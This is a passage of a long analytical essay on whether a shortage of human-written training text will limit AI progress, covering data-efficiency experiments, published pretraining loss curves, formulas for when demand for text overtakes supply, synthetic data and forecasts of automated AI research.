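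Compute-optimal datasets grow with the square root of compute, so twelve times the compute corresponds to about 3.5 times as many tokens. Training these models on 5.8 billion tokens of the newer text therefore worked about as well as training a suitably larger model on 20 billion tokens of the older text would have. Someone who argues for less data could fairly call that learning more from less.

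But good selection needs a large pool to select from. Reddit's users had already filtered the 2019 text by hand, and later teams improved on it partly because they started with far more pages. The experiment therefore supports collecting widely and then selecting, which is compatible with both positions.

Part of the twelvefold gain may also come from the choice of tests. Some recent filters use a classifier to predict which text will improve a model's performance, and the classifier can favour text that resembles the test questions. Saada and colleagues' results with quality classifiers suggest this risk is real.

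### Would it hold for large models?

Grok 4's estimated training compute was about 50 million times the largest budget in this experiment. Patel and Han doubt that their ratio holds at such scales. They argue that model research contributed mainly by making large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, chips run out of memory and moving data between them takes too long. Much of the research on architecture and software solved these problems, which hardly arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

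Other improvements work at small scale but help much more in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each token. It might cut compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵, so an experiment at the smaller scale would show almost no benefit.

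Better data, by contrast, may help less as models grow, since Mohri and colleagues found that strict filtering helps small models but can eventually hold large ones back. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer of a heavily overtrained model would have to repeat it dozens of times. For frontier models, data selection therefore probably contributes less than twelvefold and model design more than 3.7-fold.

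Broader estimates of progress also suggest that small experiments miss some of the gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compiles three such estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses that efficiency grows about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate threefold. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or only 1.9 times a year. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but the gap is what one would expect if many improvements help mainly in large runs.

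Patel and Han leave open whether synthetic text can extend a dataset without harming the model. If it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because selecting from a fixed web eventually brings little further improvement. An experiment by Roberts and colleagues a month later was partly reassuring. Rewritten text helped even a fairly large model, though mostly in subjects that the human text covered poorly.

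### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their losses

Outsiders long had to judge pretraining at the leading companies from finished products, which also reflect post-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for its pretrained models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed using this loss as a basis for shared safety limits. He regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways to harness it.

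OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.904 for GPT-4o, and about 0.76 for the point when models began to solve open mathematical problems. At these losses, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

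The decline was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The second rate is 7.1 times as fast, though it covers less than a year. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's wider range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

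In December, Anthropic followed with its own curve, also measured on internal code, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The two companies' numbers aren't comparable, because one company's code may be easier to predict than the other's, but the shapes of the curves are informative. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before that, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat.

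### Capability can rise while loss stands still

OpenAI's products improved a great deal during its flat years. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the gain came from RL, which takes place after pretraining and so doesn't affect the pretrained model's loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up in capabilities to around the arrival of reasoning models, when developers also began using more RL and more compute for each answer. One of its four measures, based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

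The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's showed a matching break in trend. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, and that this skill can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes. Its hypothesis is that OpenAI's earlier models gained mostly in that skill and its later ones mostly in pretraining, which would let overall capability rise steadily even though the loss fell unevenly.

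To test how much capability depends on loss, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, Epoch AI's capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about half of recent progress in open models seems to have come from outside pretraining, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. That progress depends more on worked examples, practice problems and verifiers than on the size of the web.

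### Why did OpenAI's loss start to fall faster?

More compute could account for much of the drop in OpenAI's loss from 0.90 to 0.76. If a developer enlarges the model and the dataset together, the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. Nobody knows how much of OpenAI's loss is unavoidable, so we can't calculate how much compute that drop would take.

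| Assumed unavoidable loss | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 11 times |
| 0.6 | 33 times |

These figures are only a rough guide, because they apply exponents from general text to a test on code. The compute used in the largest frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, elevenfold growth takes about a year and a half, and 33-fold growth a little over two years. An ordinary rise in compute could therefore explain the whole drop, but only if OpenAI had delayed the increase and then made it all at once.

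The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this is roughly what happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud as the combined result of two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in the trend. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then quickly used computing power it already had. The writer treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

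Accumulated research could have had a large effect even without a recent breakthrough. If efficiency triples each year, as estimated, two years of gains have the same effect as nine times the compute. Part of that would come from better data, since such estimates usually compare whole training methods. Research may also have sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do some of the work, but the loss figures can be explained without that.

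A flaw in the measurement may exaggerate the break. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may overstate their general progress. In Ivanov's comparison, measuring loss on web text, code or a mixture of other material gave nearly the same result, which is evidence against this. But the comparison covers open models, and OpenAI's training mixture may have changed more than theirs.

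A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also have hidden some earlier progress. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a new one in 2024. If the new tokens are 10% longer on average, each carries about 10% more information, and a model that predicts code just as well will show a loss of 0.99 per token instead of 0.90. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the flat years look flatter than they were, and the later fall looks steeper by comparison. But a change in 2024 can't explain a break in 2026. The small size of OpenAI's test sample also adds uncertainty.

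Delayed scaling and research are the most likely main cause. They explain the flat years and the sudden fall, and they fit Anthropic's steadier curve, since Anthropic had no comparable interruption to make up for. This explanation can be tested on the next few models. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog, its loss should fall more slowly, unless faster research keeps up the pace.

### What the loss record shows about a data limit

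By late 2026, a shortage of text had not stopped pretraining from improving. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining still works but had become less exciting than RL. The flat years are poor evidence of a limit, because GPT-4.5 lowered OpenAI's loss during that period and Anthropic's loss fell throughout, although both companies had access to much the same web.

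The record can't show whether more text caused the improvement, because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't publish the sizes of their datasets with it. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, doubling the training text for a model with 200 billion parameters from 10 trillion tokens to 20 trillion lowers the loss by about 0.008. Making the model about 1.6 times as large and training it on the original 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount. A chart of loss over time would look the same in both cases, although only the first uses up more of the web's text.

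Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of the date. That would separate the effect of larger budgets from that of better methods, but it still wouldn't show whether a falling loss reflected fresh human text, repeated text, synthetic text or better selection. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know the model's size, the number of distinct human-written tokens, the number of passes over them and the amount of synthetic text.

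The trend also depends on the text used to test the models. Programmers, and now AI models, keep producing code, and RL on programming generates more. A company's models could improve rapidly at predicting code while the company runs short of good text in medicine or Korean. The record therefore counts against any claim that pretraining had already stalled, but it is little evidence about whether pretraining will stall in 2028 or later.

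### Do laggards catch up because data is easy to copy?

Dwarkesh Patel sees the speed at which companies catch up as further evidence that data is important. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can question a public model and train on its answers, but it can't discover the learning rate or the details of the architecture that way. If such hidden details drove progress, Patel argues, catching up would take longer.

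Copying a model by training on its answers is cheap. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning examples. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, the full set would contain only 8 billion tokens, which a rival could buy for $80,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The company that built the original model may have spent many millions of dollars on experts, practice tasks and failed attempts before its model could produce such answers.

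But methods also spread quickly. Companies such as DeepSeek publish detailed technical reports, researchers change employers, and knowing that an approach works saves a rival from trying the alternatives. Patel and Han could run their own experiment only because someone had published a good recipe every year. So a short delay is consistent with progress through data, shared methods, or both.

The spread of reasoning models is a partial counterexample. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 and showed users only summaries of its reasoning, so a rival couldn't simply collect the full reasoning and train on it. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar reasoning ability and was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That general method was enough to reproduce much of o1's advance.

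Catching up also differs from advancing the state of the art, because a developer that is behind can train its model on the leading model's answers, while the leading developer has to find out which answers are good. A few hundred thousand examples can transfer much of the leading model's ability, which shows how valuable the right data is. It doesn't show that the leading developer found those examples by collecting more data, since much of the work may have gone into computation and better training.

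### Does it pay to train wastefully?

Patel also argues that inefficient learning can make good business sense, even though he considers it the models' central weakness. Nobody would train a programmer who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become competent, because one person can work on only one project at a time. A model can train on all that code once and then use the skill in billions of sessions.

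Paying to train a model on a specific skill makes more financial sense for common tasks. Suppose a company spends $50 million on practice environments for one skill and earns $1 per use after running costs. It recovers the money after 50 million uses. Over a billion uses, the training costs five cents per use. But if the task comes up only 10,000 times worldwide, the training costs $5,000 per use, and a human expert would usually be cheaper.

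Patel accepts that the argument depends on how predictable a job is. Much office work consists of common tasks that companies can train AI to do, and AI companies' revenues suggest that this training is very valuable. Other jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He puts software engineering in that group and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

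Much of the knowledge in such jobs is also specific to a single workplace. A model might need to learn how one factory schedules repairs, or why one hospital keeps an unusual set of records. If only 200 people will ever use what it learns, the cost of training is spread over few sessions. The workplace may also not have thousands of examples to offer, however much a developer is willing to pay.

Spreading the cost also supports the case for less data. A research programme that found a more efficient way to learn could cost billions of dollars, but its developer could spread that cost over every later model and every skill. The same holds for methods that use large amounts of compute to learn from less text, provided the developer can distil the result into a model that is cheap to run. Heavy use justifies a large investment before a model's release, whether the money goes to data or to a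 better way to learn from it.

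## Which forecasting assumptions separate the two positions?

The two sides accept most of the same measurements. They agree that text is finite, that models need far more of it than people do, and that better methods and better data have both brought large gains. They disagree about how fast these trends will continue. A small calculation shows how much each disagreement affects the date when text runs short.

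### A formula for the crossing date

Let D be the size of today's largest training set and S the effective stock of human-written text. Suppose demand for text grows by a factor of g a year, while better methods reduce the text needed for a given result by a factor of e a year. (Here e is a yearly improvement, not the mathematical constant.) After t years the largest training run needs D × (g/e)^t tokens. Setting this equal to S and solving for t gives

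t = ln(S/D) / ln(g/e)

The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues supplies the inputs for 2024: a stock of 400 trillion tokens, a largest training set of 10 trillion and growth of 2.4 times a year. Without any efficiency gains, e is 1 and

t = ln(40) / ln(2.4) ≈ 4.2 years

This puts the crossing in 2028, the same year as their median. A one-time reduction in the text needed, by a factor of k, delays the crossing by ln(k)/ln(g) years. The table applies this formula to two savings from the small experiments on fixed amounts of text, and to larger savings that nobody has achieved.

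| Improvement in data efficiency | Years added | Years from 2024 to the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.2 |
| 1.3 times, once | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 5.17 times, once | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 times, once | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| 1.5 times every year | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 2.4 times or more every year | No limit | Never |

If demand keeps growing at the same rate, a sudden thousandfold gain in data efficiency would delay the date when demand exceeds the stock by only about eight years. A steady improvement of about 1.77 times a year would delay it just as long. The stock of 400 trillion tokens already allows for about four passes over the text, so ordinary repetition wouldn't add to the delay.

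The formula treats all text as one pool, although text in one language or subject can run short much earlier. It also leaves out the extra compute that many data-saving methods need, and it assumes that developers respond to a better method by using less text. Growth of the web matters little by comparison, because even if the stock grew by 10% a year, the top of the forecast's range, the crossing would come only about six months later.

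### One jump or steady improvement?

Companies working on data efficiency mostly describe their goal as one large jump. Core Automation's target of using 100 times less data would delay a shortage of training data by 5.3 years. Matching human efficiency would delay it by 13 years, if that means using 100,000 times less data, the low end of Flapping Airplanes' estimate. Forecasters who extrapolate progress in AI software instead expect efficiency to keep improving.

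Villalobos and colleagues thought steady efficiency gains might make up for the shortage. They cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, slightly faster than training sets grow. If the amount of text needed fell equally fast, training would never use up the stock of text. But they didn't know how much of the gain came from using data better.

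The Chinchilla rule gives a rough guess. If the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, and a developer shrinks the model and the dataset equally, the text needed falls by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6, each year. The crossing would then come after 8.9 years. The 95% interval for the yearly reduction in compute runs from a factor of about 1.26 to 6.3, so the crossing could come in as little as 4.8 years or never. The uncertainty about past progress alone is wide enough to cover both positions.

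Patel and Han's experiment gives a more direct figure, at least for small models. Six years of improvements to datasets had the same effect as training on about 3.5 times as much text. That is a factor of 1.23 a year, enough to postpone the crossing by a little over a year.

The recent methods for learning from fixed text have improved faster than that. Kim and colleagues estimated a 5.17-fold saving in 2025, and Mandal and colleagues a 12.9-fold saving in 2026. But they measured these savings against different standard models, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable rate of progress. Rapid early gains are also unsurprising in a field that researchers neglected while text was plentiful. Some of the gain came from stronger weight decay, a correction developers can make only once.

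### Needing less text and using less text

A model that learns more efficiently needs less text to reach a given result, but it still improves with more text. Predicting that models will need less data for a given result is therefore different from predicting that developers will use less data. From 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year even though methods kept improving. Developers used the gains to build better models instead of building the same models from less text.

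The Chinchilla law shows how this works. Suppose a new method makes each token worth k ordinary ones, without extra compute. The loss from limited text becomes B/(kD)^β. When a developer divides a fixed compute budget C in the best way between model size N and text D,

α × A/N^α = β × B/(kD)^β

Training takes 6ND operations, so N equals C/(6D). Substituting this and solving for D shows that the best amount of text is proportional to

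C^(α/(α+β)) / k^(β/(α+β))

With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, a method that makes each token worth k ordinary ones divides the optimal amount of text by about k^0.51. If k is 5.17, the optimal amount falls by a factor of only 2.3. The developer uses the freed compute to train a model 2.3 times as large, which gets a lower loss. The crossing moves by about one year instead of 1.9. Demand for text then returns to its original level once compute has grown 5.7-fold, which takes a little over a year at recent growth rates.

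The formula for the crossing date can therefore also count some progress twice. The growth rate of 2.4 comes from years in which methods were already improving, so only faster improvement than before should lower it. If developers keep using their gains to build better models, data efficiency will have little effect on when training uses up the text, but a much greater effect on how well models can keep improving afterwards.

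### Do the gains hold at large scale?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the estimate of 2.5 times a year, treats improvements as equally useful at every scale. Some methods might instead change the exponents in the scaling law, so that their benefit grows with the size of the training run. The researchers fitted historical results with models that allowed for this and found the effect negligible.

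The earlier work implied that language models had become 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could not account for most of that gain in small-scale experiments. They removed modern components, such as newer ways of encoding word positions, from a small transformer and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other published improvements added less than another factor of 10.

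Gundlach and colleagues found much of the progress by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers and the move to Chinchilla's balance of model size and text together account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

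The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models. But the experiments compared the designs under controlled conditions, while the earlier estimate relied on separating the effects of many changes in models built by different teams. The experiments are therefore better evidence that scale matters, but not of exactly how much.

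The switch from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla's training recipe are also poor examples of a steady gain in data efficiency. The first happened only once, and the second made models more compute-efficient by training them on more text. If a few such jumps produced most past progress, an annual average makes that progress look steadier than it was.

A method's data savings could grow with scale as well as shrink. Suppose a method makes no difference with a billion tokens but raises the exponent on text, β, from 0.37 to 0.40. With 10 trillion tokens, it would do as well as the old method with 21 trillion. A small drop in β would instead make a saving seen at small scale disappear, and the experiments so far are too small to tell which will happen.

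### Does synthetic text count as new text?

AI models can already generate synthetic text in large enough quantities for training. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated about 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is roughly 46 trillion tokens a year, more than four times the largest training set the forecast assumed for that year.

Paying people to write enough new training text would be too expensive. The forecasters calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Even if developers could use all of that text and repeat it four times, it would delay the point when training datasets outgrow the supply of human-written text by less than nine months.

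In the formula, synthetic text lowers the demand for human text. In their largest experiment, Roberts and colleagues got the best results from a mixture with 32% rewritten text. If every developer adopted that share, human text would make up 68% of each training set. This would delay the crossing only once, by about five months, because the share of human text would stay at 68% however large the training sets became.

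Synthetic text could keep demand for human text from ever exceeding the supply only if its share of training data kept rising. If training sets grew 2.4 times a year while the amount of human text in them stayed the same, synthetic text would make up about 97% after four years. Roberts and colleagues' results support a share that high for mathematics and code, but not for general text.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality and its coverage of different skills. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he argues that quality will become harder to improve once it reaches the level of the best human work. Developers have so far improved their data by filtering out bad text or paying experts to demonstrate what they know. To go beyond the best human work, a model would have to produce better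 examples than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer.

Davidson expects this to slow progress without stopping it, because a difficult problem is often easier to set and check than to solve. He also notes that developers already use data close to the best human level in many fields. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

Selecting better text from a fixed web has limited benefits, so people who expect more data to keep improving models are making a forecast about synthetic text as well as the web.

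### Will compute keep growing?

Demand for text depends on how fast developers increase pretraining compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, which gives these dates if data efficiency doesn't improve.

| Yearly growth in pretraining compute | Yearly growth in text | Years from 2024 to the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 |
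| 4 times | 2 times | 5.3 |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 10.6 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they expect the growth of training compute to slow, as Villalobos and colleagues do.

Slower growth in compute would make a shortage of text less urgent, but it could also slow the search for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if many improvements help only in larger training runs, some apparent progress in algorithms comes from rising compute budgets. Slower compute growth would probably still affect demand for text more than the search for better methods. If compute grew fivefold a year and data efficiency 1.5-fold, demand for text would reach supply after 9.2 years. If compute growth fell to twofold and efficiency stopped improving, models would improve more slowly, but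 demand would not reach supply for 10.6 years.

The forecasts also depend on how developers spend their compute. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that prices have risen little, from about $30 per million output tokens for GPT-4 to $50 for Anthropic's Mythos. He thinks developers have kept models fairly small partly to train new ones more often. If model size didn't grow at all and all extra compute went to pretraining, demand for text would grow fivefold a year and would have overtaken supply in 2026.

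Disclosed training sets have grown far more slowly than that, at a recent pace of 1.35 times a year. If that pace continued, the largest would reach 400 trillion tokens in about 2034, compared with 2029 at 2.4 times a year. The actual pace depends largely on how much of the new compute goes to reinforcement learning.

### Common office work or unfamiliar jobs?

The date when demand for training data overtakes supply matters less if the main goal is for AI to do common office work, because companies can pay for the demonstrations and practice tasks needed to train it. For rarer jobs, progress depends more on how quickly AI can learn unfamiliar work.

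*On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* summarizes Patel's view: AI learns a skill only if developers have many well-specified, verifiable examples of it, although models can combine skills to some extent. The essay rejects this view even for current models. If Patel is right, progress depends on collecting data for one skill after another; otherwise, a model trained on enough different skills might learn the rest on the job.

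Greenblatt expects the second. He proposes training models in a wide variety of simulated situations where they have to work out what is going on, learn from feedback and manage limited resources. A model that became very good at this could learn a job at the chipmaker TSMC by doing it, without having trained on TSMC's data. This kind of data efficiency differs from needing less text in pretraining, and a developer might even use more data to produce it.

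Current models show some of this ability. Greenblatt estimates that a model can learn about as much about a large, unfamiliar program in an hour as a person does in a few weeks, but then levels off well short of someone who has worked on the program for two years. He says earlier models matched only about a day of human familiarity. These are informal impressions, and software is the field where models have had the most practice.

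Patel objects that intelligence doesn't replace experience. He expects that a bright recent graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replies that someone who learns quickly would do well after some time to train, practise and talk to experts, because most fields are fairly shallow. The example supports Patel only if the model gets no such time, and Greenblatt only if models can use that time as well as a capable person does. Models' plateau on large programs is some reason to doubt that they can.

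Greenblatt also thinks that AI could transform the world without mastering politics or business negotiation, if it became good enough at designing chips, robots and factories. If so, AI would need less data to have a large effect. But this doesn't show that a model could learn politics or negotiation.

### Could AI research solve data efficiency?

Many forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research, and some think those systems would then discover how to learn from much less data. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that he expected full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031. He thinks AI research suits AI because a model can run many small training experiments and measure whether each one worked. His median expectation is that automation would then fit four or five years of AI progress into one.

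Computing power would grow much less in that one year than it normally does in five, so better algorithms and data would have to make up the difference. Greenblatt estimates that five years of overall progress would take about eight years' worth of progress in algorithms. If data efficiency normally improved by 1.5 times a year, eight years' worth would reduce the text needed about 26-fold. Closing a 50,000-fold gap with human efficiency at that rate would take almost 27 years' worth.

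Reaching human efficiency would therefore probably require a new learning method, not just faster progress on the current one. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also concludes that AI will probably need new paradigms. It describes Davidson as optimistic that they will come quickly, because human learning shows that such efficiency is possible.

Davidson argues in the Forethought essay that automated researchers could develop the method inside a data centre. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games, as AlphaZero did. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for sound and images. On this view, a method that learned quickly in simulated tasks would very likely learn quickly in offices and factories. The examples are good evidence that learning methods transfer between fields,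 but AlphaZero and transformers both needed enormous amounts of practice or data in each new field.

### Does better training data need human experts?

Patel had doubted that research could speed up so much, partly because he thinks expert data has driven recent progress. Greenblatt believes that removing the last two doublings of expert-written data would make little difference to AI research, and that AI companies spend roughly 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replies that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that an input can be important even if it is a small share of spending. But Greenblatt's main claim is that companies now get better practice tasks chiefly by knowing which ones to build and having models help build them, and more experts wouldn't necessarily improve either.

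The two positions are closer on pretraining data. Greenblatt regards the move from OpenWebText to later web datasets as research that needed chips and careful testing but very little expert writing. Patel and Han agree that automated researchers could test such improvements, so their finding that most gains came from data is compatible with a rapid speed-up.

Davidson identifies another way automated researchers would depend on human data. Current models understand transformers well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI system invented a replacement, future models would have only a few papers to learn from and might be worse at using it. The developer could have AI systems write a large body of examples, but this would take time and compute.

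He calls this a "paradigm tax" and argues that progress would be slower but would still accelerate. For example, if three successive advances that would have taken 12, 9 and 6 months each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and 9 months, so each would still be faster than the one before. But this holds only if the tax lengthens each advance by about the same proportion. If each new method were harder than the last to explain to the next model, the acceleration could disappear.

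### Better algorithms without more compute

Automated research could increase the number of ideas much faster than companies can build data centres. Methods that help only in larger training runs would then be less useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough compute to use them. If a company has algorithms rated 8 and compute rated 10, doubling the algorithms to 16 raises capability only from 8 to 10 until the company adds more compute.

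*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds that when a method makes capability rise more steeply with compute, developers with larger fixed budgets gain more from it. A company that already does enormous training runs might therefore gain a good deal from new algorithms even if its budget stopped growing.

Davidson thinks the problem is real but small, because AI companies probably measure progress over short periods. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead ran its 2026 algorithms with the 2025 budget, the 2025 algorithms might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. That is a 2.5-fold gain, so most of the improvement would remain without any extra compute.

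This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results, which cover a decade of enormous growth in training budgets. A method that gains little from one year's growth in compute can still gain a great deal from ten years' growth. We don't yet know how large the effect is at today's leading companies, and Davidson has asked them to publish the results of such tests at fixed budgets.

The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty in models of automated research. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or more human researchers. It did in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

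### What AI researchers can do so far

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's best human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. From this they calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

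That is evidence that AI can speed up research in general, but it doesn't show that the extra research is making models more data-efficient. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the same figures as strong evidence that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderate evidence for runaway acceleration. The speed-up so far rules out the view that a lack of compute would block any benefit from extra research labour. Compute could still become the limit later, and methods that need larger training runs could tighten that limit.

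A direct test of AI's ability to invent a training method gave a much weaker result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to find an improvement as good as a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models hadn't seen. The technique trains a model to learn from its own mistakes, which is closely related to learning more from each attempt. The best AI-designed method achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

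This test covers one technique and models available by October 2026, so it is weak evidence of what models will be able to do in 2027. But it measures invention more directly than overall research speed does. AI could greatly speed up a company's research by writing code, finding bugs and running experiments while people still supplied the important ideas. That help would also speed up research on data efficiency, but a new learning method might still take years.

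### How past forecasts have held up

In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI, according to Villalobos and colleagues. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses were still falling in late 2026, so scaling had not stalled. This fits his forecast but is only weak evidence for it, because someone who had put the chance of a stall at 40% would also have expected scaling to continue. Amodei's estimate implied a 90% chance of that outcome and theirs a 60% chance, so the outcome favours his estimate by a factor of only 1.5.

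A shortage could also slow progress without stopping it, a possibility that a yes-or-no forecast misses. In the Forethought essay, Davidson says he thinks this happened in 2025. Progress would have been faster with more good web text, he says, but reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. His view is plausible because developers turned to training that needs less human text, though nobody can observe what would have happened with more of it.

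Villalobos and colleagues have a mixed forecasting record. In 2022 they predicted that good text would run out by 2024, which was too early. In 2024 they called synthetic data one of the most promising ways around a shortage, and by 2026 several developers were using trillions of synthetic tokens. They were less hopeful about data selection because earlier experiments had found that it helped less than tripling the dataset. Patel and Han's 3.5-fold gain is slightly better than a tripling, but it took six years.

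Forecasts of overall AI progress have been both too fast and too slow. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted one and later raised this to about 75%. The group's later forecasts were too cautious. In August 2026, even under its most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues now think the speedup did reach that level in November.

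Other forecasters have also changed their minds without agreeing on a date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He reports that Patel, who long doubted that automated research could bring such rapid progress, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Their November forecasts followed METR's report on the speed of AI research, so they are only weak evidence about how much text future models will need.
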